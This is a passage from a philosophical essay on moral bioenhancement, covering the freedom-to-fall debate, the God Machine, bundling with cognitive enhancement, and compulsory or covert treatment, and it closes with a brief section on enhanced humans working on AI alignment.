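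In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) replied that Harris had misunderstood what a drug for sympathy would do. He seemed to imagine that it would make people feel sympathy whether or not anyone was suffering. But sympathy is always for somebody, because of something that has happened to them. A woman with more of it would feel more when she heard that a colleague's child had died, but not while running an ordinary errand. A drug that clouded her awareness of other people's suffering couldn't count as enhancing her sympathy.

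Harris says weakness of will calls for something like "stiffening the sinews" instead of moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu answered that this metaphor can only mean strengthening motivation, which they had been recommending.

Their reply describes an ideal drug, and real ones may work differently. According to Siegel and Crockett, extra serotonin makes people recoil from a vivid signal of harm without working out the consequences, which sounds more like Harris's description. Neither side can therefore settle in advance whether a treatment bypasses reasoning, and each drug has to be checked.

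Diéguez and Véliz think that a treatment can bypass reasoning and still leave people freer. They cite a 2015 experiment in which Sellaro and colleagues passed a weak current through the medial prefrontal cortex of Dutch students. The stimulation reduced the students' unconscious bias against people with Moroccan names. Nobody gave the students arguments or told them that they were biased, yet the researchers suggested that the current had strengthened their control over unwanted reactions. Diéguez and Véliz admit that one study can't refute Harris, and this one was small, with 60 participants. Still, it shows how a treatment could help people act on their considered views without giving them arguments.

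They concede, however, that a person is less free if someone changes her empathy by hypnosis or alcohol, or alters her motives without her consent in a way that bypasses her reasoning. This is clearest for the first thing she does afterwards, before she has had time to think about what has happened to her.

### The comparison with upbringing

Much ordinary moral improvement also bypasses reasoning. Douglas gives the example of a man who keeps cheating on his partners and decides to stay away from the bars where he meets women. He tells his friends, so that he will be embarrassed if they see him there. His plan keeps certain desires from arising without correcting any false belief. In a stranger example, a man who thinks he should care more about the global poor sets his television to show images of poverty too briefly for him to notice, and they gradually make him more sympathetic. If these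 methods are permissible, it is hard to see why a drug with the same effect wouldn't be.

Harris answered that both men use their reasoning, because they choose these methods deliberately and for reasons they understand. But Pugh points out that someone who decides to take a drug does the same. Harris's distinction also fails when one person uses such methods on another. A US naval prison once painted its holding cells Baker-Miller pink, after studies suggested that the colour reduced aggression. Nobody reasoned with the prisoners, yet few people would say that the paint violated a freedom more precious than life. The comparison depends only on whether the paint would have been acceptable if it had worked.

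Pugh turns this into a dilemma for every objection based on freedom. The critic has to claim that the freedom is valuable enough to outweigh the harm that moral bioenhancement would prevent. But the more valuable she thinks it is, the more objectionable pink walls become, because they interfere with it too. If she values it little enough to accept the walls, preventing murder may also justify interfering with it by drugs.

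A critic could respond by finding a relevant difference between a drug and a wall. Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel propose that people have more control over influences that reach them through the senses. A prisoner can see the pink wall and may come to suspect its purpose, but he can't see a molecule. This seems right, though it wouldn't apply to images that flash by too quickly to notice, or to a drug whose effects somebody has explained to him.

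The comparison is more awkward for Harris when it involves children, because he recommends socialization, education and parental supervision as reliable methods of moral enhancement. A three-year-old who has to sit on the stairs every time she bites her brother will come to dislike biting well before she can follow an argument against it. Douglas notes that such early discipline probably acts directly on the emotions, and that even Kant, who thought morality was a matter of reason, allowed a limited role for rewards and punishments.

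One could reply that the child will eventually be able to question what her parents taught her. Harris himself says he wants people who acquire new values to be free to keep testing them. This requirement is sensible, and it could separate acceptable treatments from unacceptable ones better than asking whether they work on reasoning or emotion. A drug that made a man less aggressive would meet it if he could still ask whether he had become too meek, but not if the drug made that question seem pointless to him.

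### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu developed the God Machine from a 1969 thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In it, Jones has decided to shoot Smith. A third man, Black, also wants Smith dead and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into shooting if he hesitates. Jones doesn't hesitate, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems entirely to blame.

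Persson and Savulescu reverse the case by imagining a "freaky mechanism" in your brain that would force you to make the right decision if you were about to make a wrong one. If you make the right decision yourself, for good reasons, the mechanism stays idle. You then seem to deserve as much praise as anybody else, although you couldn't have decided otherwise. If that is correct, the second step of Harris's argument is false.

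The God Machine, an imaginary computer, extends this to everyone. It monitors all the mental states of every human being and can change them within nanoseconds, but it acts only to prevent grossly immoral behaviour such as murder, torture and rape. Just before or just after someone decides on such an act, the machine changes his mind or makes him forget the idea, without his noticing. A man on his way to kill his neighbour with a hammer might think that he would rather go home, or wonder why he had brought a hammer. The machine doesn't interfere with petty theft or tax evasion, because Persson and Savulescu think that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse.

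Harris called the machine "horrific". He compared people under its surveillance to someone in a locked room who doesn't know the door is locked but still isn't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu replied that someone who wants to stay and never tries the door stays freely. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris pointed out that John Locke, who made the locked room famous, had said that the man inside stays voluntarily but isn't at liberty to go.

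Harris added cases of his own. If officials secretly cancelled your passport, which you are proud of and find reassuring, it would be odd to say that they had done you no harm as long as you never travelled. Some seriously ill people save up painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. They would lose something if the machine replaced the painkillers with sugar pills, even if they never took them. And if the machine wiped out Harris's Italian while he slept, he would be worse off even before he next tried to speak it.

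Both sides seem to be partly right. Frankfurt's example suggests that a person can be responsible for an act she couldn't have avoided, and Harris's examples show that losing an ability can be bad even if she would never have used it. But the abilities Harris chose are harmless or valuable, unlike the ability to murder one's neighbour, which most people wouldn't miss. Specker and colleagues quote Savulescu and Persson as saying that the law already forbids serious crime, and that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss from making it impossible.

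Harris also claimed that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu replied that people could still learn from lesser wrongs. They quoted Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes a couple torturing their small daughter and asks why anyone should have to know good and evil "when it costs so much".

The harder problem is that the machine would have to recognize which killings are wrong. A machine that couldn't might well have made Claus von Stauffenberg forget his plan to kill Hitler with a briefcase bomb in 1944. Harris doubts that any such machine could make the necessary distinctions. He adds that it would have to think for itself, and might conclude that the pleasures of sight and sex tempt people into sin, then arrange for all future children to be born blind and incapable of sexual pleasure.

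Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the God Machine's list of forbidden acts. Some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would stay on the list permanently, and the machine would stop members from voting to remove them. This limits what the assembly could do wrong, but it doesn't protect against a mistake in the permanent part of the list. Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that even a God Machine that never intervened would leave people unfree, because they would live under its power.

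Another worry, raised in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, is that people couldn't justifiably praise themselves or anyone else for refraining from terrible acts. Since nobody notices when the machine steps in, a man who has never killed anyone can't tell whether he chose not to or the machine stopped him. Frankfurt's example shows that he may deserve praise, but it doesn't show that anybody could know he does. This uncertainty seems a minor drawback compared with ending murder, and people already find it hard to tell whether a neighbour behaves well from kindness or from fear of prison.

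### What Persson and Savulescu concede

Persson and Savulescu agree with Harris that the God Machine takes away some of people's freedom and isn't a moral enhancement. In their last reply to him, they say the machine might still be justified, since freedom has to be balanced against other values such as well-being.

Harris accused Persson and Savulescu of contradicting themselves. In 2008 they had called for moral enhancement strong enough to ensure that nobody would misuse weapons of mass destruction, and said that it should be compulsory. By 2016 they were talking about improving people's motivation, which would not ensure that. They answered that moral enhancement and devices like the God Machine are different things, and that they had never claimed such devices were an example of moral enhancement.

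That removes the contradiction, but a treatment that improves people's motives and leaves them free to fall will still sometimes fail, and in a large population those failures matter. In the earlier example of a million people who could each cause a catastrophe, even a hundredfold cut in their willingness left a risk of about 1% a year. The God Machine could remove that risk, but only by taking away the freedom that Persson and Savulescu told Harris their treatments would preserve. They can still defend moral bioenhancement as a way of lowering the risk, but other safeguards would then be needed against the people it doesn't change enough.

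### Bundling and the right to decline

Harris mostly had universal treatment in mind, and his objection is much weaker against bundling. A woman who doesn't want her motives altered can turn down both treatments, which preserves her freedom to fall but leaves her without the cognitive enhancement.

If she accepts, she has chosen the moral treatment deliberately and for reasons she understands. Harris accepted the unfaithful man's decision to avoid bars on the same grounds. He could reply that some free choices destroy later freedom, and he compared the God Machine to selling oneself into slavery. But a slave gives up control over nearly everything, while a woman who has become less prone to rage can still do almost anything she could before. If the treatment is a daily pill, she can also stop taking it, although she would then no longer meet the legislator's condition.

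Another worry is whether a person's new motives would really be her own. According to Pugh, DeGrazia thinks a desire belongs to a person if she identifies with it, and if her identification doesn't result mainly from influences she would find alienating on careful reflection. Suppose a chemist wants only the intelligence treatment and accepts the moral one because it is required. A month later, a famine appeal makes her give away a third of her salary. If she is glad she has changed, DeGrazia would probably say that she acted freely. But if she regards her generosity as an irritating side effect, she fails his test, even though she consented to the treatment.

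Some philosophers would say that her signature is enough, because a person who validly consents to a change in her desires is exercising control over her own mind. Their argument depends on whether her consent was valid when she stood to lose so much by refusing.

Bundling also preserves the freedom to do harm that worried Persson and Savulescu, since a would-be attacker can decline the bundle and keep the same motivations. Harris's objection doesn't apply to screening, which leaves motivations unaltered, but a researcher who passes the test could still choose to do wrong soon afterward.

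### Changes before birth

Parents who choose an embryo partly for its likely temperament don't override anybody's motives, because the embryo has none. The child grows up with whatever temperament she was born with, as everyone does. If the selection made her a little more agreeable than average, she would be in the same position as millions of people who are agreeable by luck, and nobody says they lack free will.

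Harris can hardly disagree, since according to Persson and Savulescu he accepts that women are no less free than men, though both sides think women are on the whole less inclined to violence. Harris also recalls that in 1985 he described a society that eliminated supposedly male vices by having only female citizens, and treated it as a defensible thought experiment. If people can be born gentler without being less free, changes before birth don't threaten the freedom to fall.

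Jürgen Habermas offers a different objection, which Hauskeller has applied to moral enhancement. When parents try to improve a child by talking to her, she can eventually disagree with them, but when they choose her genes, they decide before she can say anything. Habermas thinks choosing a child's genes creates a lasting inequality between the designer and the person designed, and threatens people's understanding of each other as free and equal.

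This objection doesn't depend on the freedom to fall, and Harris isn't well placed to use it, since Pugh lists him among the liberals who have strongly criticized Habermas's case against genetic enhancement. The objection also applies equally to parents who select for intelligence, so anyone who accepts it should reject both the cognitive and the moral half of a bundle for embryos.

It also exaggerates how much say children have in their upbringing. The three-year-old on the stairs can't debate her parents' rules about biting, and by the time she can, she will already have the temperament those rules helped to produce. If she later decides that she is too gentle, she can question her gentleness as easily whether it came from her upbringing or from an embryo clinic, though it may be hard to undo in either case.

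Bundling for adults can be defended on the ground that the adult agreed to both treatments, even though the moral one overrides motives she already has. A child never agreed to her genes, so selection before birth needs a different defence, which is that she had no earlier motives for them to override. A state that treats an adult against his will can use neither defence.

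## Compulsory, conditional and secret enhancement

Moral enhancement might appeal to people who worry that they aren't generous enough, but someone planning a massacre has no reason to ask for it. Persson and Savulescu therefore wanted it to be compulsory, and compared it to schooling and to fluoride in drinking water. According to Gibson, they defended this view again in 2013 but have since moved away from it.

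### Compulsion and volunteers

Compulsion would make a big difference if the treatment were strong, but much less if it were weak. In the earlier example, a thousand people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, so the yearly risk is 63%. If only fifty of them volunteer for a treatment that works perfectly, the risk is still 61%. If the law gets nine hundred of them treated, the risk falls to about 10%. But if the treatment makes each person only a third less willing to cause a catastrophe, treating nine hundred of them leaves a risk of 50%.

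A voluntary programme might reach many more future attackers if it treated children instead of adults. The parents of a future attacker don't know that he will become one, so they may be nearly as likely to accept the treatment as anyone else. But the effect would have to last for decades, and nobody has a treatment like that. Specker and colleagues mention the question of whether parents should make this decision for their children.

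Rakić (2014), in *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias*, accepted more of Persson and Savulescu's case than Harris did. He agreed that people often fail to do what they believe is right, and that moral enhancement could do more about this than cognitive enhancement. But he wanted it to be voluntary, because he thought compulsion would deprive people of the freedom to do right intentionally. He considered that freedom essential to being human, and its loss a form of Ultimate Harm. In his view, anyone who would give it up for a better chance of survival has a "survival-at-any-cost" bias.

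According to Gibson's summary, Persson and Savulescu replied that nobody has unlimited free will, and that some restrictions people never chose, such as disgust at eating faeces, are good for them. Rakić answered that free will is a threshold that a person either reaches or doesn't. Even if he is right, a drug that made cruelty somewhat less tempting would leave nearly every choice open, so it is hard to see why it would push anyone below the threshold.

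Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, treat the dispute as part of a larger choice between extinction, totalitarian rule and voluntary moral enhancement. They think governments could prevent somebody from making a new pathogen in a basement only by watching everyone much more closely. Such powers might become permanent. Compulsory moral enhancement seems to them partway to the same kind of rule. They hope that people who chose to become more farsighted and more respectful of other people's liberty could avoid both extinction and totalitarian rule.

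But the person in the basement is unlikely to choose this, so the authorities would still have to watch for him. A defender of compulsion could add that one injection might restrict people less than a lifetime of surveillance. Rakić and Ćirković also concede that totalitarianism does less harm than extinction. If these harms differ in degree, a small loss of freedom could be worth accepting to avoid a large risk of extinction, and saying so isn't a bias. They argue better against compulsion when they write about what governments might do with such a power than when they treat any loss of freedom as a kind of extinction.

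Voluntary enhancement also depends on people wanting it. Rakić suggests that they might volunteer in order to be happier, as moral people tend to be. Gibson, who would also prefer a voluntary programme, is unconvinced because so many people worried about COVID-19 vaccines.

### The price of refusing

Bundling seems like a sensible compromise because it gives people a reason to accept the moral treatment without forcing anyone. It could also protect against people who refuse. Suppose the intelligence treatment would make a thousand murderous people capable of serious attacks, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe per year. If they all refuse the bundle because they don't want to become kinder, they never gain that ability. The moral drug would then protect everyone even though none of them took it, and a sugar pill would have the same effect if they believed it would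 make them kinder.

This stops working if an attacker expects to keep his plans despite the moral treatment, which would be reasonable with any drug researchers have tested so far. Bundling also does nothing about people who are already capable.

Most of those who refuse would be harmless, and it matters whether the rule treats them fairly. Someone who turns down the bundle keeps everything she had before, so it looks like an offer rather than a threat, unlike a prisoner's choice between treatment and a longer sentence. But she can still lose out if her rivals accept. If a hundred equally good translators compete for twenty jobs, each has a one-in-five chance. If eighty of them then accept the bundle and become so quick that they win every job, the twenty who refused have no chance.

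The intelligence treatment causes part of this damage by itself. A translator who wants no drug in her brain would lose her chance of a job even if the state imposed no condition. The condition adds a burden only for people who want to be cleverer but don't want to change what they care about. They must choose between their livelihood and their present motives, and a person who agrees under that pressure hasn't consented in a very meaningful way. Someone who wants the treatment to help her write a better novel is under much less pressure.

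Savulescu, Douglas and Persson, in *Reply to Commentaries*, suggest that a moral treatment most plausibly preserves autonomy when the person autonomously chooses it and it weakens a desire that was restricting her autonomy. A translator who can't control her temper and wishes she could might meet both conditions. Her colleague, who has no desires she would like to lose, does not meet the second, and if she is desperate for work, she may not meet the first either.

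A state could reduce the pressure by forbidding employers to ask whether applicants had taken the treatment, by letting people stop the moral drug after a trial period if the cognitive treatment was also reversible, or by requiring the moral treatment only for very large increases in intelligence. Each of these measures would also make the rule less effective.

### Is it like a licence?

Defenders of bundling can compare it to a licence. A technician who wants to work with dangerous viruses has to train first, and nobody thinks her consent to the course is worthless just because she would lose the job by refusing. Some schools admit only children who have had certain vaccines. In both cases, the authorities allow something risky only if people first make it safer for everyone else.

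The comparison fails in one important respect, because a licence doesn't change what anyone wants. The technician can finish her course thinking half the safety rules are pointless and spend her evenings campaigning against them. After a moral treatment, she might no longer want to campaign. A vaccination changes her body, but it doesn't weaken her attachment to her opinions or her family.

Licences are also easier to revoke than enhancements. If the technician breaks the rules, the laboratory can lock her out, but a state can't easily remove intelligence from someone who has stopped taking her moral drug. A licence also covers only one activity, whereas altered motives would affect the rest of a person's life too.

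It might therefore be better to let anyone have the intelligence treatment, but require enhanced people who want to work with dangerous pathogens in a laboratory to accept the moral treatment as well. The novelist could then become cleverer without having to become gentler. This would restrict far fewer people, although it would not cover an attacker who could do the work in a basement.

It would also make it less important where people had got their enhancement. If one country insists on bundling and its neighbour doesn't, people who dislike the condition can cross the border, especially if they are rich. Suppose that a hundred of the thousand murderous people do this. The yearly risk is then about 10%, the same as under the compulsory programme that missed a hundred of them, and still much lower than 63%. But a country whose best scientists were leaving for treatment abroad might well drop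 the condition. A rule on laboratory work would at least apply to those scientists when they came back.

### The argument for secrecy

An open compulsory programme would also miss some people. Crutchfield (2019) proposes secrecy as the solution, arguing in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be secret.

He assumes that the treatment is safe and effective and that humanity needs it to prevent Ultimate Harm. Because it would protect whole populations from mass death, he classifies it as a public health measure. On that view, it should be compared with quarantine and water fluoridation rather than with a doctor treating one patient, and restrictions on liberty are easier to justify. He collects a list of values from several frameworks for public health ethics and asks which kind of programme serves each value better.

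In his open programme, doctors give children the moral treatment the way they give vaccines, and it goes on the children's health records. In his secret programme, children get it at the same time as their vaccinations, but nobody tells them or their parents, and the records don't mention it. He also suggests putting it in the water supply or the ventilation of public buildings. The table lists his verdicts.

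| Value | Better programme | Crutchfield's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Secret | Nobody can refuse, and nobody suffers from knowing about it |
| Liberty | Secret | The state doesn't need fines, isolation or prison for people who refuse |
| Equality | Secret | The rich can't pay their way out, and doctors who disagree can't withhold it |
| Fairness | Secret | Nobody can leave the burden to others |
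| Autonomy | Secret | People find it easier to accept the new motives as their own |
| Transparency | Open | The public knows what is happening |
| Trust | Open | Discovery of a secret programme would damage trust |
| Solidarity | Open | People might join together to protest |

Crutchfield offers no way to rank these values. He points out that utility, liberty, equality and fairness have been more central to moral and political philosophy than transparency, trust and solidarity, and says his opponents have to show why the latter three should take priority. He also accepts that his argument "cuts both ways", because someone who finds secret treatment intolerable could conclude that compulsory treatment is wrong too. Two years later, in *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, Crutchfield (2021) dropped the condition and argued that everyone should receive such a substance without their knowledge.

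### Is it public health?

Alexander Zambrano objected that public health ethics doesn't permit this. According to Crutchfield's *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, Zambrano thinks officials may restrict liberty to prevent a harm only if they can say what the harm is and how it would come about, and have direct evidence that it is imminent or would be without the restriction. Quarantine meets these conditions, but restrictions meant to prevent Ultimate Harm don't, because that harm could be a virus, a war or something nobody has thought of, and there is no direct evidence that any of them is about to happen.

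Crutchfield replies that the test would rule out many measures nearly everyone accepts. Fluoride prevents tooth decay that is years away. Doctors isolate patients with a new infection before anyone knows how it spreads, and officials recall spinach from a whole region before they know which farm's spinach is making people ill.

These are good counterexamples, but the measures are mild or temporary. A shopper can eat cabbage for a week during a spinach recall, and a patient leaves isolation when she recovers. It seems reasonable to require more evidence for a permanent change to everyone's character than for measures like these. Zambrano's conditions may be about right for such a change even if they are too strict for public health in general.

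### How much safer would secrecy make anyone?

In *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, Austin-Eames (2023) accepts Crutchfield's view that the programme is a public health matter but disputes his conclusions. Austin-Eames agrees that an open programme would leave more people untreated and so raise the risk of Ultimate Harm. But he argues that nobody knows by how much, and that a tiny increase in risk wouldn't justify deceiving billions of people. He compares a covert programme to a government disguising COVID-19 vaccines as flu vaccines. In the summer of 2021, only 3% of people in the UK had refused the COVID-19 vaccine, and he thinks reaching them this way wouldn't have been worth the damage to trust.

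The comparison is a little too favourable to openness. People who refuse a vaccine are probably not much more infectious than anyone else, whereas the people who refuse a moral treatment may include most of the dangerous ones. If an open programme reaches 900 of the thousand attackers and a secret one reaches 990, treating the extra ninety people cuts the yearly risk from about 10% to 1%. Austin-Eames is still right that nobody could defend the secret programme without first having estimates of these numbers.

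He also questions the claim that knowing about the programme would make people unhappy. Some would hate it, but others might be delighted to become better parents and live among kinder neighbours.

On liberty, Crutchfield is right that a secret programme needs no prisons for people who refuse. But he also claims in his book that an intrusion is worse when people know about it. Austin-Eames answers that not knowing gives people only the illusion of freedom. A woman whose brother secretly empties her savings account is poorer even before she finds out. An open programme at least lets people decide whether to take the treatment or accept the penalty for refusing.

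### Keeping the secret

If people learned that their government had been secretly altering their values, the result could be disastrous. Austin-Eames expects riots, perhaps terrorism, and suspicion that other programmes, such as vaccination, weren't what they seemed. If parents then stopped vaccinating their children, some of the children would die of measles.

Crutchfield thinks that keeping the secret would be hard but not impossible. But the arithmetic behind Persson and Savulescu's argument that a large population is bound to include a murderer also implies that a large conspiracy is bound to include a whistle-blower. Suppose that a thousand people know about the programme, including chemists, factory managers and officials, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance of exposure is then 63% within a year and over 99% within five years.

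He suggests that the administrators could take the treatment too, which might strengthen their moral motivation to keep quiet. It might just as easily do the opposite, because an official who has become more honest could find it unbearable to keep deceiving her neighbours.

Secrecy would also make it hard to find out whether the treatment was hurting anyone. If a drug causes seizures in one child in ten thousand, doctors usually discover this by comparing the records of children who took it with those of children who didn't. In a secret programme the records wouldn't mention the treatment, and if the programme worked as intended, there would be hardly any untreated children to compare. Crutchfield considers a version with terrible side effects in 10% of people and doesn't think they would much change the comparison between secret and open programmes. But an open programme could stop when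 the first thousand children fell ill, while a secret one might continue for years before anybody noticed the connection.

In his book, Crutchfield plays down the importance of transparency. He cites evidence that it sometimes lowers trust in governments, and that many people prefer not to follow how officials make decisions as long as they could look if they wanted to. Austin-Eames replies, and Crutchfield admits, that nobody could look into a programme they had never heard of.

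### Whose motives are they?

Crutchfield's most surprising claim is that compulsory treatment is better for autonomy when it is secret. He thinks an autonomous person must reason independently of outside manipulation and have authentic desires. Compulsory treatment, he argues, interferes with her independence equally whether or not she knows about it, but knowing makes it harder for her to embrace her new kindness as her own.

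Zambrano replied that people who know about a treatment can resist it and decide whether to accept the motives it gives them. Crutchfield answered that if they could do this, the treatment wouldn't work. He added that knowing about an influence often doesn't help people resist it. For example, two identical grey squares, one in a dark frame and one in a light frame, look like different shades even to someone who knows they are the same.

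Austin-Eames also doubts that people could simply reject a deep desire. If you learned that somebody had manipulated you into wanting to help your family, you would probably still want to. His own reason for preferring openness is that people can refuse a treatment beforehand only if they know about it. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone could overcome the effects later.

To test Crutchfield's idea of authenticity, Zambrano imagines an evil genius who secretly makes people's motives worse. These people would accept their new cruelty as their own, so by Crutchfield's standard it would be authentic. Crutchfield accepts this conclusion. He argues that if outside causes made desires inauthentic, nobody would have any authentic desires, because every desire has outside causes. Even a desire for watermelon can come from seeing a display at the front of a shop.

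Crutchfield's view goes too far. A forged signature on a cheque doesn't become a man's own because he can't tell it from his. Shoppers can walk past the watermelons, notice that they aren't hungry, or remember that they came for bread, but someone whose desires a stranger has rewritten overnight can't do anything similar. Austin-Eames points out that Crutchfield's view would also make a brainwashed person's beliefs authentic, as long as the brainwashing was thorough enough. The view can't be a good test of autonomy if it rates perfect brainwashing above clumsy brainwashing.

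A government could combine secrecy with bundling by hiding the moral drug inside the intelligence pill. That would reach attackers who would have refused the pill if they had known about the moral drug. But patients would have consented only to the intelligence enhancement, so bundling would lose its main advantage over compulsion.

### Living under someone else's power

Even an honest programme gives somebody the power to choose other people's motives. In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow bases his objection to this on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. Pettit imagines a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can do whatever he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could start interfering at any time. On this view, people are unfree if someone else can reshape their motives at will, even if that person never does.

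Parents and teachers also have power over children's motives, but Sparrow thinks education works differently. Drawing on Habermas, he argues that a teacher treats a pupil as somebody who could eventually answer back, and owes her reasons she could accept. He thinks a person who alters someone else's brain treats her as an object and needs to ask only whether the method works. Sparrow would say this even if a lesson and a drug produced the same change in the brain. He makes an exception for people who alter their own brains, where the worst that can happen is that an earlier self tyrannizes a later one.

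By this standard, the secret programme is the worst, because people can't resist a power they don't know about. Bundling is harder to rank, because a woman who accepts the bundle takes the drug herself, but officials choose what it does and what she loses by refusing. If they later changed the drug to make people more respectful of officials, she would have to take the new version or lose access to the cognitive treatment.

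Courts and elections usually keep a government's power over its citizens under democratic control, but they work less well when the government can alter citizens' motivations. If a government raises taxes too far, angry voters can remove it, but a government that can make voters less angry weakens that check. A fixed public formula for the alterations, which only a court or a large majority could change, would be safer than letting a ministry adjust them.

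Sparrow doubts that we could trust anyone with moral enhancement. If people are too wicked or short-sighted to handle the weapons they already have, they seem unlikely to handle moral drugs any better. He expects that authoritarian governments would find it easier to make people docile than to make them good. A country would need strong institutions and educated, rights-respecting citizens before it could use moral enhancement safely, and he thinks a country like that probably wouldn't need it.

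His last point is more convincing about war and climate change, which he blames largely on economic and political inequality, than about a lone attacker. A well-governed country with excellent schools can still contain somebody who wants to release a virus, but it could spend its money on vaccines and laboratory security instead of changing everyone's character.

### Which motives are better?

Whoever runs the programme also has to decide what counts as an improvement. Sparrow argues that nearly everybody may approve of altruism and a sense of justice, but that a real programme would have to decide how much of each people should have. A judge whose sympathy increased more than her sense of fairness might let a swindler off because he cried in court. Even if most voters agreed on the amounts, they would be imposing their own view of good character on everyone else.

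A treatment can also have both good and bad effects. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that more empathy may lead people to treat their own group better but retaliate more harshly against outsiders. Officials would have to decide whether that was an improvement overall.

One possible solution is to let the enhanced people decide. Rakić and Ćirković come close to this when they discuss "post-persons", future beings with better moral judgement than ours and a stronger inclination to act on it. They argue that we would therefore have a duty to accept post-persons' moral judgements, even a judgement that wiping us out was justified. Such a judgement is unlikely, they think, because post-persons would presumably feel they owed something to the people who created them.

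The logic holds only if we already know that the enhancement has worked. If a treatment produced beings who wanted to exterminate everyone else, most people would take that as evidence that it had gone wrong. Sparrow also worries about people who merely claim to be enhanced. Dictators have often said that only they can safeguard the nation, and a bogus science of moral enhancement would let them claim scientific proof. Even a genuine science might lead to proposals that enhanced people should have more votes.

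DeGrazia's more modest answer is to change only the traits that every reasonable moral view condemns. This resembles Douglas's search for counter-moral emotions, and it works well for some traits. Utilitarians, Kantians and Christians can agree that a man would be better if he no longer enjoyed torturing animals, without first settling the footbridge case.

It also leaves a lot out. People may agree that a trait is bad but disagree on how much else they would give up, such as a father's fierce protectiveness towards his children, to be rid of it. The most dangerous person may have none of the agreed bad traits, since terrorists often believe they are fighting for justice.

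People can also be confidently wrong about which views are reasonable. In 1952 an English court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency for a relationship with a man, and put him on probation on condition that he take hormones to suppress his sexual desire. He consented, but the alternative was prison. The treatment targeted a desire that the law and much respectable opinion then condemned. Legislators who want to list bad motives should ask which motives would have been on that list seventy years ago.

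A state that bundled cognitive enhancement only with reductions in sadism and impulsive violence would still make fewer mistakes than one that tried to produce its ideal citizen, but it would also get less protection.

### What the public thinks

Most of this debate has gone on without asking the people who would take the drugs. Budić, Galjak and Rakić (2021), in *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*, surveyed 337 people in Serbia online, using a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Median support was just below the midpoint of 4 and was lower among people with more education, at 3.93 for those with no degree, 3.66 for those with a bachelor's degree and 3.48 for those with an advanced degree.

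In one scenario, a child bullies the respondent's child every day, and the school can give the bully a pill for four weeks to increase his empathy. Respondents were much more favourable when the scenario offered a video game instead of a pill. Those who leaned utilitarian supported moral enhancement more, though the link was fairly weak.

Whether treatment was voluntary explained less of the variation in people's answers than philosophers might expect. Budić and colleagues looked for groups of questions that people tended to answer in the same way. Questions that made the issue personal, such as those about one's own child, explained 29% of the variation, and fear of change explained 16%. Questions about letting people choose the pill for themselves explained only 6%. People may still care about freedom, since a value that everybody shares produces little variation.

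These were volunteers, 70% of them women and over a third with advanced degrees, so they don't represent Serbia. But Specker, Maartje Schermer and Peter Reiner got similar results in an earlier American study, which Budić and colleagues set out to replicate. The American researchers asked 293 people about a programme to increase empathy in a 13-year-old bully, and found them less willing to support a mandatory pill than a mandatory video game.

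These studies are at least an early sign that many people wouldn't rejoice at compulsory treatment, although Austin-Eames was still calling for research on the question in 2023. They also suggest that Gibson's voluntary programme would struggle to recruit enough people. Neither study reports what people think of bundling or of secret treatment.

The Americans were also more willing to accept treatment for a child who had already bullied someone than for children who might do so in future. That fits a prediction by Sparrow (2017) in *Moral bioenhancement worthy of the name*. He concedes that a politician who proposed compulsory treatment for everybody might ruin their political career, but thinks the public might well support forcing it on minorities or on individuals it regards as "deviant".

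## Augmented humans as the builders of aligned superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced people could work out how to build a superintelligence that doesn't kill us, whereas Persson and Savulescu feared that a few enhanced people might harm everyone else.

### Why make the researchers smarter?

*Why would making humans smarter help?* proposes first shutting down the companies racing to build superintelligence. Scientists would then make many researchers a step or two smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, and give them years or decades to solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure whether this would work, but they call it the most promising of several routes and want people to explore the others too.

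Yudkowsky and Soares think that even brilliant people can't reliably tell a real solution to the alignment problem from one that merely looks good, though they don't think the problem is unsolvable. Generations of alchemists couldn't tell the difference between knowing how to turn lead into gold and wrongly believing they knew, though the two ought to feel different. An alchemist's mistake wasted some lead and perhaps his savings, but a team that was wrong about a superintelligence might get everyone killed, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that augmented researchers would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would expect an idea to work only when it would.

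Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve it would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that people who couldn't solve it themselves would have no good way to check the AI's solution.

### Would augmented people be safe?

Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned", meaning that even the most intelligent people have the same basic concern for others as everyone else. An AI that talks like a person may have entirely different motives, but they see no particular reason to expect a modestly smarter human to have them. The augmented researchers would need only enough intelligence to design a safe superintelligence as a separate mind, so they wouldn't have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger.

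Augmented people would share other humans' brain architecture, so their motives would likely fall somewhere in the human range. This offers limited reassurance, because that range includes murderers and everyone Persson and Savulescu were worried about.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher who now works on augmentation, wants to go far beyond today's geniuses. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the target at seven standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 205. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived. This target is "modest" compared with a superintelligence, but nobody has ever met anyone that intelligent, so nobody knows how similar to the rest of us they would be.

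Yudkowsky and Soares therefore rely heavily on their conditions. Choosing visibly altruistic people is screening rather than bundling, because it does not alter their motives. The slow increase and the well-designed institution are precautions in case the examiners choose badly or power changes someone they chose well.

### Choosing the researchers

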